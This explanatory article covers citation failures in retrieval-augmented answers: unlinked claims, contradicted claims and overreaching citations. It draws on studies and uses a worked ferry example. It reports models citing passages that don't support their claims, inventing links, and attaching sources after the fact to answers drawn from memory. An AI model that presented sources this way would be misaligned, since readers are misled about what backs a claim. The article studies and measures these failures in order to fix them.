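# Unlinked claims, contradicted claims and citation overreach in retrieval-grounded answers

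## How a grounded answer is made and what it means to support a claim

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents found by a search. Without the search, the model can use only its model memory, which is what it learned in training (also called parametric knowledge). That memory stops at a certain date and comes with no references. A RAG system gives the model passages from real documents and usually returns an answer with links to them. Web search assistants work this way, and so do many research tools in law and medicine. The result is a grounded answer, which should be based on the documents the system retrieved.

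The main advantage of a grounded answer over an ordinary chatbot reply is that a reader can follow its links to check its claims. But a claim may have no working link, or its link may lead to a passage that contradicts it or to one that is on the right subject but doesn't establish it. Telling these cases apart requires a fairly exact understanding of how the links were added and what a passage must do to support a claim.

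### From question to cited answer

Google's documentation for Gemini, its family of language models, describes how one deployed system produces a grounded answer. An application sends the user's question to the model, which assesses whether a web search would improve the answer. If so, the model writes and runs one or more queries, processes the results and composes a response. The response includes annotations, each linking a stretch of the text to a web address. In Google's example, the question is who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. The first sentence of the answer, that Spain beat England 2-1 in the final, links to Al Jazeera. The second, that this was Spain's record fourth title, links to the site of UEFA, which runs the tournament. Each annotation contains the page's address and title but not the passage that would support the claim, so the reader has to find that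 passage on the page.

Some systems cite smaller units of text. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, splits plain-text documents and PDFs into sentences before the model reads them, so the smallest unit the model can cite is one sentence. Sentence-level citation is less common in research prototypes. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers on generating text with evidence, found that 43% cite whole documents, 40% cite paragraphs and 12% cite sentences.

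The retrieved evidence is everything the system fetched for a question, and the cited passage is the passage that the citation for a particular claim points to. The retrieved evidence can contain good evidence for a claim even when the citation points somewhere else.

Standard RAG doesn't produce citations. As Schreieder and colleagues note, it only instructs the model to base its answer on the retrieved documents, and the builder has to add a mechanism for references. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, distinguish two. In generation-time citation, the model writes the text and the citation markers in one pass, choosing each marker based on what it has written so far and the evidence it has been given. In post-hoc citation, the system drafts the answer, then adds or checks citations in a second pass over the whole draft. According to *C²-Cite*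 (2026), one pass takes less computation but depends on the model following the citation format, while two passes take more but work with models that haven't been trained to cite.

The search can also come after the answer. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) compares several designs for short factual questions. In a retrieve-then-read system, the system searches with the question, and the model answers from the passages and picks one as its support. In post-hoc retrieval, the model first answers from memory. The system then searches with the question and answer together and attaches the highest-scoring passage that contains the answer. Both designs return an answer with a pointer to a passage, so a reader cannot tell which design produced it.

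### Splitting an answer into claims

In *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) represent an answer as a set of statements s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, where each statement sᵢ has its own set of citations Cᵢ drawn from the collection of documents. In practice, they split the answer at sentence boundaries, since a sentence typically holds one coherent statement.

The unit to check is the claim, one statement that a reader can check by itself, because a sentence often contains several. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write short biographies and counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence. If a source supports three of them but doesn't mention the fourth, any single verdict on the sentence will mislead. They therefore split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and scored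 it by the fraction that a chosen source supports. An all-or-nothing rule would give zero to a biography with two thirds of its facts supported, the same score as one with a tenth supported.

Getting from sentences to claims takes some work. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, built a tool called Claimify that does it in four stages:

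1. It cuts the answer into sentences and keeps some of the surrounding text with each one as context.
2. It drops sentences with nothing checkable in them and trims the uncheckable parts from the rest.
3. It looks for ambiguity. "They will update the policy next year" is useless to a checker until someone knows who "they" are, which policy and which year. If the context doesn't settle the matter, Claimify discards the sentence and doesn't guess.
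4. It rewrites what remains as standalone claims, with any inferred context in brackets.

Metropolitansky and Larson judge how well a text has been split into claims by whether the claims follow from the text, cover everything checkable in it, and keep enough context. They deliberately don't judge claims by how small they are, because splitting has no natural stopping point. For example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into one claim per state, and then further into claims such as "California exists".

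Context is the hard part. Suppose an answer reports that, on a podcast about electric vehicles, the host's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. A splitter extracts "John Smith supports government regulations", which reads perfectly well alone. A checker then finds Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare and marks the claim false, although nothing it found conflicts with the original sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson propose to catch this by outcome. Write the claim again with as much context as possible, gather evidence separately for both versions, and compare the verdicts. Missing context does harm when restoring it would flip the verdict. (They add a caveat for cases where the reasons matter as well: two versions can both pass on evidence about two different people.)

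Lost context can also let a false claim through. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) give the example of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. A model's biography of her includes a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim is shortened to "Ann Jansson won a medal", a page about a different Ann Jansson supports it. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents this mix-up. Including her birth date and club as well adds too much, because a page that confirms a true fact about her then doesn't count as support unless it also gives her birthday. Gunjal and Durrett recommend adding just enough to identify the person or event, and preferring details that many documents are likely to mention.

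Splitting a claim into sub-claims helps only if each sub-claim gets its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised the F1 score for verdicts (on a scale from 0 to 1) by about 0.06 on the PHEMEPlus dataset when every sub-claim came with matching evidence. When the sub-claims all shared the evidence for the original claim, the gain was negligible, and on another dataset the score fell by 0.07. This is a fair argument for attaching citations to single claims instead of grouping them at the end of a paragraph, as is common.

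### Entailment, contradiction and the neutral case

A claim can relate to a passage in three ways. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues collected about 570,000 examples by showing people a photo's caption, without the photo, and asking for three new captions. The instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field."

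- **Entailment:** "There are animals outdoors" is definitely true if the caption is. Anyone who accepts the first has to accept the second.
- **Neutral:** "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true. The caption leaves open both the age of the dogs and the existence of a stick.
- **Contradiction:** "The pets are sitting on a couch" is definitely false, since the dogs can't be running and sitting at once.

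The neutral case is the easiest to misjudge. The caption about the puppies has the right animals doing roughly the right thing, so someone reading quickly might accept it as supported.

Two sentences can contradict each other only if they concern the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "a boat sank in the Atlantic" conflict if they describe one sinking, but both can be true if there were two. Bowman and colleagues point out that if we always assumed a shared event, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court would contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today". They largely avoided the problem by tying both sentences to one photo. A claim and a retrieved web page aren't tied together in this way, so a verifier (a model that judges whether a passage supports a claim) has to work out whether they concern the same event before it can label them contradictory.

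Entailment in this sense is looser than logical proof. *Defining Textual Entailment*, by Korman, Mack and colleagues, gives counterexamples to each of a series of definitions from formal logic and concludes that a text entails a claim if a typical reader would be justified in inferring the claim from it. This definition allows the reader to use ordinary background knowledge. For example, "There are Algerians in Paris" entails "There are Algerians in France" because a typical reader knows that Paris is in France, even though logic alone can't establish that. The definition also makes entailment relative to an audience, since a chemist can see that a sentence about ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is about FeSO₄·7H₂O and most other people can't.

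High probability isn't enough for a source to support a claim. From "John entered a million-ticket raffle" a reader can infer that John almost certainly lost, but the text doesn't entail that he lost. An older and widely used definition asked only whether a reader would take the claim to be most probably true, so it would count the raffle sentence as support. For citations, the stricter test of entailment seems right, because someone who follows a link behind "John lost the raffle" expects to find the result, not just the number of tickets. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) borrows a phrase from argumentation theory for this standard: evidence must "license a claim rather than merely accompany it", and it must license the whole claim.

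Korman and colleagues also show that adding text can undo an entailment. In their example, from the children's book *The Giving Tree*, "And the tree was happy" is followed by "But not really." A system that cites single sentences could quote the first sentence accurately and still misrepresent the story.

### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out a procedure for judging whether sources support what a system writes, using a standard called "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). A claim s at time t is attributable to a set of passages P if an ordinary listener would agree, with some chosen level of confidence, to the sentence "According to P, s". The definition includes time because whether a claim such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true depends on when it is made.

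The claim first has to make sense on its own. In the running example, a user asks for Harrison's first solo album, learns that it was *Wonderwall Music*, and asks how old he was when it came out. The system answers "he was 25 years old." This can't be tested until it specifies who "he" is and when he was 25. The testable version is "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released." The source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his birth date, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. The paragraph doesn't state his age, but it is easy to calculate from the two dates, so the claim counts as supported.

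So support can include a step of reasoning. How long that step can be is a matter of judgment, and Rashkin and colleagues list some awkward cases. In one, a passage gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader also has to know that those three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical versions.

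Their annotators first read the system's output without the source and decided whether they could understand it. Hiding the source mattered because people who have already read it tend to fill the gaps in a vague answer. They then read the source and decided whether it fully supported all of the information in the output. Misleading wording, missing context or a slightly altered detail was enough for the output to fail. Five people judged each example, and the majority verdict was used.

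Rashkin and colleagues applied the test to whole outputs, so one unsupported detail made the whole output fail. Applying the test to one claim at a time shows which detail is unsupported. Even then, the result is only yes or no, and "no" covers both a source that doesn't address the claim and a source that contradicts it. Distinguishing those two cases requires the three-way labels.

### Truth, support and use

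The AIS test does not assess whether a claim is true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left this out, and left the quality of the source to other measures. Bohnet and colleagues defend the same choice for question answering. They argue that factuality is hard to judge for all but the simplest questions, but a reader who can see the source can judge how far to trust it.

A claim can be true but unsupported by its cited source, or supported but false, as two of Korman and colleagues' examples show. Albany is the capital of New York and Austin is the capital of Texas, but an answer that cited the first fact as evidence for the second would contain a true but unsupported claim. "The moon is made of green cheese" entails "The moon is made of cheese", so a system that retrieved a page asserting the first and cited it for the second would make a supported but false claim.

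There is a further question, which is whether the model used the source at all. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate it with the capital of Germany. The system has retrieved one document that gives Berlin as the capital and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. It answers "Berlin" and cites the first. Perhaps the model took the answer from that document. Or perhaps it had the answer in model memory already and attached a document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The printed answer is identical either way. (A sloppier match on the word "Berlin" would produce a citation to the nightlife page, and then support fails too.)

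Under one definition, a citation is faithful if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. A model can draw on a passage and still write something the passage doesn't contain, so using a passage doesn't guarantee that it supports the claim. Citations added after the answer is written don't show that the model used the cited passages. In post-hoc retrieval, the search runs after the answer is written, so the cited passage can't have contributed to the answer, however well it supports the claim.

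This matters little to someone who only wants to know the capital of Germany. Wallat and colleagues are more worried about legal and medical questions, where the documents are complex and checking a claim against them takes skill. Readers of those answers are likely to rely on the assumption that the model worked from the documents it cites. Comparing the answer with the passage can't confirm that assumption, because it doesn't show where the claim came from. Finding that out takes experiments on the model itself.

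## The three failures and how to tell them apart

Researchers had names for unsupported text before language models started citing sources. The general term is hallucination, which covers fluent text that is false or that the model's source doesn't support. It is usually divided into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are still common in papers about grounded answers, but their meanings have shifted, and neither covers bad citations.

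### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators compare 500 BBC articles with five one-sentence summaries each, four written by models and one by the BBC. The annotators marked every stretch of a summary that the article didn't support and classified it as either an intrinsic hallucination, which misuses material from the article, or an extrinsic one, which adds material that isn't in the article.

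One of the articles is about Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. A model's summary of it mentions "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This counts as intrinsic because Khan and the office of mayor both appear in the article, although the article only fails to confirm that Khan had held the office. Another summary calls the candidate Nigel Goldsmith. This contradicts the article, but it counts as extrinsic because "Nigel" appears nowhere in it. The two labels therefore don't depend on whether the article contradicts the summary.

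It became the criterion a year later. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, define an intrinsic error as one that contradicts the source and an extrinsic error as one that is neutral to it, and treat these as the 2020 categories. Their example is a report of an earthquake north of the Italian city of Lucca. A summary that moves the earthquake to central Italy makes an intrinsic error, and one that adds seven deaths makes an extrinsic error. (The deaths are a borderline case, since the report mentions that there were no immediate reports of injuries.)

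*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses the same version, which is now standard. If an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021, the hallucination is intrinsic. If an article on COVID-19 vaccines mentions clinical trials but not China, and the summary adds that China has started trials, the hallucination is extrinsic, because the added claim can't be checked against the article.

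An extrinsic hallucination can be true. One model in the 2020 study correctly dated the London election to 2016, a year that the article doesn't mention. Journalists often add background like this, and all three annotators agreed on some extrinsic material in 73% of the BBC's own summaries. But over 90% of the models' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

All of these definitions assume a source, but chatbots often answer without one. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, redefines "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" to cover that case. In *HalluLens*, an extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the model's training data, and an intrinsic one is inconsistent with the input or merely unsupported by it. The summary that adds Chinese vaccine trials, a textbook extrinsic case in 2022, is therefore intrinsic under the 2025 definition. Weng (2024), in *Extrinsic Hallucinations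 in LLMs*, had already used "extrinsic" in the training-data sense.

Both senses are in use. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey that came out after HalluLens, keeps the source-based one. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, use the training-data one and credit it to Ji and colleagues' survey, although that survey defined the word by the source. Papers don't always explain which sense they mean, and the share that define hallucination at all has fallen steadily since 2021, according to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026). So a claim that a method detects most extrinsic hallucinations could refer to either of two quite different abilities. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that comparing performance across hallucination benchmarks partly means comparing their definitions.

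### Why a bad citation doesn't fit

Every version of the pair compares a claim with a body of information, whether an article, a prompt or the training data. A citation also points to one particular place, which can be the wrong one even if the claim is correct.

*Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) gives the example of someone asking when there was a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One retrieved document identifies Kinshasa as the capital and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. If the model answers "1960", no citation could help, because no retrieved document supports that date. The paper calls this response failure. If the model gives the right date but cites an irrelevant document in place of the one about the capital, only the citation has failed. Neither "intrinsic" nor "extrinsic" describes this second case, since the retrieved evidence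 supports the answer.

They measured the effect on questions that take two to four paragraphs to answer. Even on the questions it answered correctly, the best of the 18 models they tested cited only 87% of the necessary paragraphs. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of open biomedical questions, also points to a separate problem, citing the wrong paper. Its audit found no detectable association between this error and whether the answer was otherwise grounded. That doesn't show the two are independent, but it gives no reason to expect a check on one to catch the other.

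Newer vocabularies have the same gap. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) has categories for defamation, faulty code and confusion about dates, but none for a citation that fails to support its claim. *CiteAudit* (2026) defines a "citation hallucination" as a reference that matches no real publication, which excludes a reference to a real paper that doesn't establish the claim.

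### The tests in order

Four tests separate the failures. A checker applies them to one claim at a time and stops at the first label that fits.

1. Contradiction: does any retrieved passage contradict the claim, whether or not the answer cites that passage? If so, it is a contradicted claim, unless other retrieved evidence entails it. In that case the sources conflict.
2. Entailment: do the cited passages together entail the claim? If so, it is supported.
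3. Link: does the claim have no citation, or only citations to missing or unrelated sources? If so, it is an unlinked claim.
4. Topic: is a cited passage on the right subject without entailing the claim? This is citation overreach, and it is all that can be left by this point.

An unlinked claim or an overreach also requires checking whether other retrieved evidence entails the claim. If it does, the system can keep the claim and correct the citation. If it doesn't, the system has to change the claim or search again.

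The test for contradiction comes first because changing the citation can't repair a contradicted claim. If the link test came first, a wrong departure time with no citation would count as unlinked, and the system might search for a source for it. *CoVer* (2026), a method for checking claims against conflicting evidence, uses a similar order. It first checks whether the evidence refutes the claim. If the claim looks supported, a second check rejects passages that merely quote a rumor, concern a different time or person, or are related to the claim without stating the fact. But CoVer has only two final labels, so it labels a claim that fails the second check "refuted". That would be a mistake when checking citations, because a claim that goes beyond its source may well be true.

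When sources conflict, the tests can't determine which one is right. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that every evaluation needs a conflict policy, a rule fixed in advance about which source prevails. Suppose one retrieved timetable supports a claim and a newer one contradicts it. If the policy favors the newer one, the claim counts as contradicted. Without a policy, the evaluator should report that the sources conflict.

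The entailment test considers the cited passages together because a claim sometimes depends on more than one of them. In the Kinshasa coup example, a reader who doesn't already know that Kinshasa is the capital needs both documents.

*Verified Misguidance* (2026) describes "phantom citations" to pages that were real and authoritative but that users can no longer reach. The claim may be accurate, and the model may have read the page, but the claim is unlinked because the reader can't check it against the source.

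The scheme is least exact in separating unrelated sources from on-topic ones, because relatedness comes in degrees. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), a six-label scheme for scientific citations, also separates "unrelated" from "partially supported". A workable rule is that a passage is on topic if it concerns the same person, thing or event as the claim, so that a hurried reader could mistake it for evidence. Checkers will still disagree. When two models graded citations for OpenBioRQ, one found that 15.9% gave the claim no support and the other found 10.6%, and telling some support from none is arguably easier than telling related sources from unrelated ones.

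Evidence found elsewhere has to entail the claim, just as a cited source does. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of numbers in papers written by AI research agents, shows why a matching figure isn't enough. Some of the papers reported a standard deviation as a mean, or gave the result of a single run as an average over several. In a few cases the only match for a reported number was an unrelated line in the records, such as a timer.

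The answers to these questions form a failure signature for each label. "Either" means that the answer doesn't affect the label.

| Label | Does a retrieved passage contradict the claim? | Do the cited passages entail it? | Does a citation lead to an on-topic passage? | Does other retrieved evidence entail it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | No | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Contradicted | Yes | No | Either | No |
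| Sources conflict, support cited | Yes | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Sources conflict, support not cited | Yes | No | Either | Yes |
| Unlinked, with evidence | No | No | No | Yes |
| Unlinked, without evidence | No | No | No | No |
| Overreach, with evidence | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Overreach, without evidence | No | No | Yes | No |

"Other retrieved evidence" includes a passage that completes a cited one. So the Kinshasa answer that cites the coup report but not the document about the capital is an overreach with evidence, and adding the second document to the citation fixes it.

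Researchers agree most about the contradicted label. *Mycelium* (2026), a comparison of hallucination datasets, found an equivalent label in five of them, under names that range from "Conflict" to "Unwanted Intrinsic". Another dataset it covers, FactCheckBench, comes closer to the full set of tests because it records whether retrieved evidence completely supports, partially supports, refutes or is irrelevant to a claim. But those labels describe evidence that a fact-checker found, so they don't show whether the answer cited that evidence.

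### A worked example

Suppose a traveler asks about a ferry and the system retrieves three passages. The ferry and the passages are invented.

- P1: "From November to March the ferry runs on weekdays only. The last boat leaves at 17:30."
- P2: "In a three-month trial on the morning boats, folding bicycles were carried free."
- P3: "An adult single costs 6 euros."

The system's answer contains five claims.

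| Claim | Citation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| In winter the ferry runs on weekdays only | P1 | Supported |
| The last boat leaves at 18:30 | P1 | Contradicted |
| Bicycles travel free | P2 | Overreach, without evidence |
| The crossing takes 25 minutes | None | Unlinked, without evidence |
| An adult single costs 6 euros | None | Unlinked, with evidence |

The weekday claim replaces "from November to March" with "in winter". An ordinary reader would accept that, so P1 entails the claim.

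P1 gives the last departure as 17:30, which contradicts the time in the answer. A reader can easily find this error because the citation points to the right passage. Of the three failures, it is also the most likely to make someone miss the last boat.

The bicycle claim leaves out the limits in P2, the passage it cites. P2 covers only folding bicycles on morning boats during a three-month trial, and the past tense suggests that the trial is over. The claim looks well sourced because P2 does mention free carriage for bicycles on this ferry. P2 doesn't rule out free travel for every bicycle, so the claim doesn't contradict it. P1 and P3 don't mention bicycles, so there is no better passage to cite.

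The last two claims look the same on the page because neither has a citation. P3 entails the fare, so the system only has to add the link. No passage gives a crossing time. The 25-minute figure may have come from the model's memory and may be correct, but the retrieved passages can't confirm or refute it.

The older terms sort these errors differently. Under Ji and colleagues' definition, the departure time is intrinsic, while the bicycles and the crossing time are extrinsic. The reasoning that made "Nigel" extrinsic in 2020 would make the departure time extrinsic, because "18:30" appears in none of the passages, and the bicycle claim intrinsic, because it misuses material from P2. Under the HalluLens definition, all three are intrinsic, since the input doesn't support any of them. The fare isn't an error under any of the three definitions, although a reader can't check it.

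### Claims that fail in two ways

A claim can match more than one description. If the answer gave the 18:30 departure without a citation, the claim would be both uncited and false according to P1. Under the order of the tests, it counts as a contradicted claim, which is the more useful label because it leads to a correction. A checker can still record the missing citation, since the corrected time will need one.

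A claim can also overreach the passage it cites and be contradicted by a different one. Suppose the system had retrieved a fourth passage, "Full-size bicycles cost 3 euros", and the answer still cited P2 for free travel. A checker that read only the cited passage would find an overreach. But the fourth passage contradicts the claim, so the right label is contradicted, and the traveler should expect to pay. The contradiction test therefore has to cover every passage the system retrieved.

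Many apparent double failures come from judging a long text as a whole. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) reports extrinsic errors in 58.8% of the summaries in its data, intrinsic errors in 22.0% and both in 9.63%. In RAGTruth, a dataset of retrieval-based answers, a single response can also be labelled with both baseless information and a conflict with the evidence. Splitting such a text into claims usually puts each error in a different claim.

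### Claims that change label when split differently

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also change the labels. Suppose an answer cites P1 for "In winter the ferry runs on weekdays only and the last boat leaves at 18:30", and P1 supports the weekday schedule but contradicts the departure time. Treated as a single claim, the sentence is contradicted because one part is false, and a system that deleted it would also lose the correct fact about weekdays. Splitting it gives one supported claim and one contradicted claim.

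The opposite mistake is to accept a whole statement because part of it is supported. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when a statement with several parts was not split, the verifier tended to call it supported on evidence for only some of them. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), a study of scientific citations, uses the label "partial evidence" when the source supports one part of a claim and gives no basis for judging the rest. It uses a separate label, "over-generalization", when the claim broadens a specific finding in the source. Splitting solves the first problem by isolating the unsupported part, but it doesn't help with "bicycles travel free", which is a single statement that is too broad.

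How far a citation reaches also affects the label. Suppose the sentence is "In winter the ferry runs on weekdays only and the crossing takes 25 minutes", with P1 cited at the end. If the citation covers both halves, the crossing time is an overreach, because P1 is about the right ferry but doesn't support that claim. If the citation covers only the first half, the crossing time is unlinked. There is no correct label unless the system specifies how far its citations reach. The choice makes little difference to the repair, because no retrieved passage supports the crossing time.

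A careless split does more damage when it removes a condition. P1 has no summer timetable, so "In summer the ferry runs every day", with a citation to P1, is an overreach. If the split shortens it to "The ferry runs every day", it becomes a contradicted claim, and the system would be correcting an error that the answer never made. A split can also hide a contradiction. "On Sundays in winter the last boat leaves at 17:30" contradicts P1, because there are no Sunday boats in winter, but "The last boat leaves at 17:30" passes as supported.

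The method in *The Warrant Gap* guards against this by splitting a claim into parts such as who, what, when and where, but scoring the retrieved text for each part against the full claim. In the Sunday example, the checker would assess the departure time against a claim that still includes "on Sundays in winter". Hedges should also be kept. Liu and colleagues point out that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, so the verifier should receive "bicycles probably travel free" with the "probably" intact. They treat claim extraction as a design decision for whoever builds the evaluation. Two auditors who agree about every passage can therefore report different numbers of contradicted and overreaching claims for the same answer.

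## Unlinked claims: statements with no source behind them

The ferry fare and the crossing time were both unlinked claims, but a retrieved passage supported only the fare. Other unlinked claims have a citation to a web page that doesn't exist, and readers have to click the link to find out.

### Evidence retrieved but not cited

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts examine how a RAG system handled 200 medical questions, from the search results to the answers. The search returned 16 passages per question, of which about 3.5 were relevant. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, cited 27.4%.

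Some of the uncited passages may have gone unused. But the study also listed the facts an adequate answer to each question must contain. When the system had retrieved evidence for one of these facts but GPT-4o hadn't cited it, the answer still included the fact 58.8% of the time, leaving readers with no link to the evidence.

A system can find unlinked claims by checking each claim in an answer twice. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a competition entry on scientific question answering, checks claims against all ten retrieved documents and then against only the cited ones. If many more claims pass the first check than the second, the retrieved documents contain the evidence but the citations are missing or wrong.

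### Gaps filled from memory

The search often doesn't find the fact. For 31% of the questions in the medical study, none of the 16 passages was relevant. The system gets no warning of this. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) points out that a semantic search always returns its highest-ranked passages, even when the answer isn't in its index.

Those passages can be relevant and still not contain enough to answer the question. Suppose the question is when the director of *Parasite* was born. One passage names Bong Joon-ho as the director and another mentions an award the film won. Neither gives his birth year, but a model may add one from its training data.

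Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured what models do in this situation in *Sufficient Context*. They define a context as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a system can do it before writing anything. For the same reason, a context containing a wrong answer can count as sufficient.

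They labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of the labels, so they used it to sort questions from three larger datasets. In MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient, even though the dataset comes with its own passages.

Models were less likely to decline once they had passages to read. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Part of that drop is desirable, since many of the passages did contain the answer. The results on the hand-labelled questions separate the two situations:

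| Model | Context | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sufficient | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Insufficient | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | Sufficient | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | Insufficient | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sufficient | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Insufficient | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

Only about 52 of these questions had insufficient context, so the percentages are rough. On the larger datasets, the leading models were right 35–62% of the time with insufficient context. They sometimes guessed correctly on a yes/no question or supplied a missing fact. For example, one context listed the actresses in a film but not the role that one of them had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*, and the model filled it in correctly. That counts as a success in an accuracy score, but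 in a grounded answer it is still a claim with no source behind it.

Telling a model to decline when it lacks evidence doesn't solve the problem, at least for smaller models. Chen and colleagues instructed 12 models of up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions that had insufficient evidence, and some refused more than a quarter of the questions they could have answered.

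### Links to pages that never existed

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links themselves in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They checked links in the output of ten commercial models and agents on a set of research tasks, and another 168,021 links in three models' answers to experts' questions in 32 fields. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

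Their program requested each address and, if the request failed, looked for the page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had once existed, so they called the link stale. Otherwise, they counted it as invented. On the research tasks, 5.4% to 18.5% of each model's links failed, and 3.0% to 13.3% were invented. A real page that the archive never copied also counts as invented, which would make the figures for invented links too high, so it seems too strong for Rao and colleagues to call them lower bounds.

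Deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. Most of that gap comes from Google's agent, which invented 13.3% of its links and produced nearly three quarters of all the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight models with ordinary search.

For four of OpenAI's search models, none of the failed links had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues think this fits a model that writes addresses itself instead of copying them from search results, though they couldn't inspect the systems. Kim and colleagues found that 11.1% of GPT-4o's references and 34.5% of Llama's matched no retrieved passage. In a sample of these unmatched references checked by hand, 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's could not be verified to exist. So a reference from memory may well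 be real, but how likely that is depends heavily on the model.

Training may also contribute. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a study of research-level mathematics, compares models released in 2025 with their 2026 successors, all without internet access. The newer models cited far more, so each response contained more fake references, although the share that was fake didn't rise in every case. The paper conjectures that training with search tools teaches a model to cite, and that it keeps citing when it can't search.

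Rao and colleagues wrote a small program, urlhealth, that the model can call to check its own citations. It labels each link as live, dead, probably invented or unknown, and the model can then replace the bad ones and check again. On 435 questions, the share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, gpt-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

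These results are good, with two reservations. First, the program couldn't classify 10–20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block bots. When the researchers opened a sample of those links in a real browser, 11% were dead, which would add about two percentage points to GPT-5.1's failure rate. Second, urlhealth only checks that a page exists. A model that replaces an invented address with a real page on the same subject may have turned an unlinked claim into a citation overreach, so the new page still has to pass the entailment test.

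### Choosing a repair

The system should first check the retrieved evidence for a passage that entails the claim. If there is one, the system should cite it, which takes nothing away from the answer. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* prunes citations that don't entail their claims, but pruning alone isn't enough, because it leaves those claims unlinked unless the citations are replaced.

If the retrieved evidence doesn't contain the fact, the system can search again. This is worth the extra work when the answer depends on the claim, and it works best before the answer is written. *RECTIFY* (2026), a tool for diagnosing failed RAG answers, similarly checks retrieval before grounding, because it is hard to judge whether an answer is faithful to its evidence when that evidence is weak.

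Chen and colleagues built a scorer called RINSE to detect insufficient evidence early. It checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any of them offers an answer, and whether a small language model classifies them as sufficient when given them together. Given one sufficient and one insufficient set of evidence, RINSE ranked the sufficient set higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model and 50% for guessing. It takes 36.5 milliseconds, so a system could run it on every question, though it would still miss a fair number of cases where evidence is lacking.

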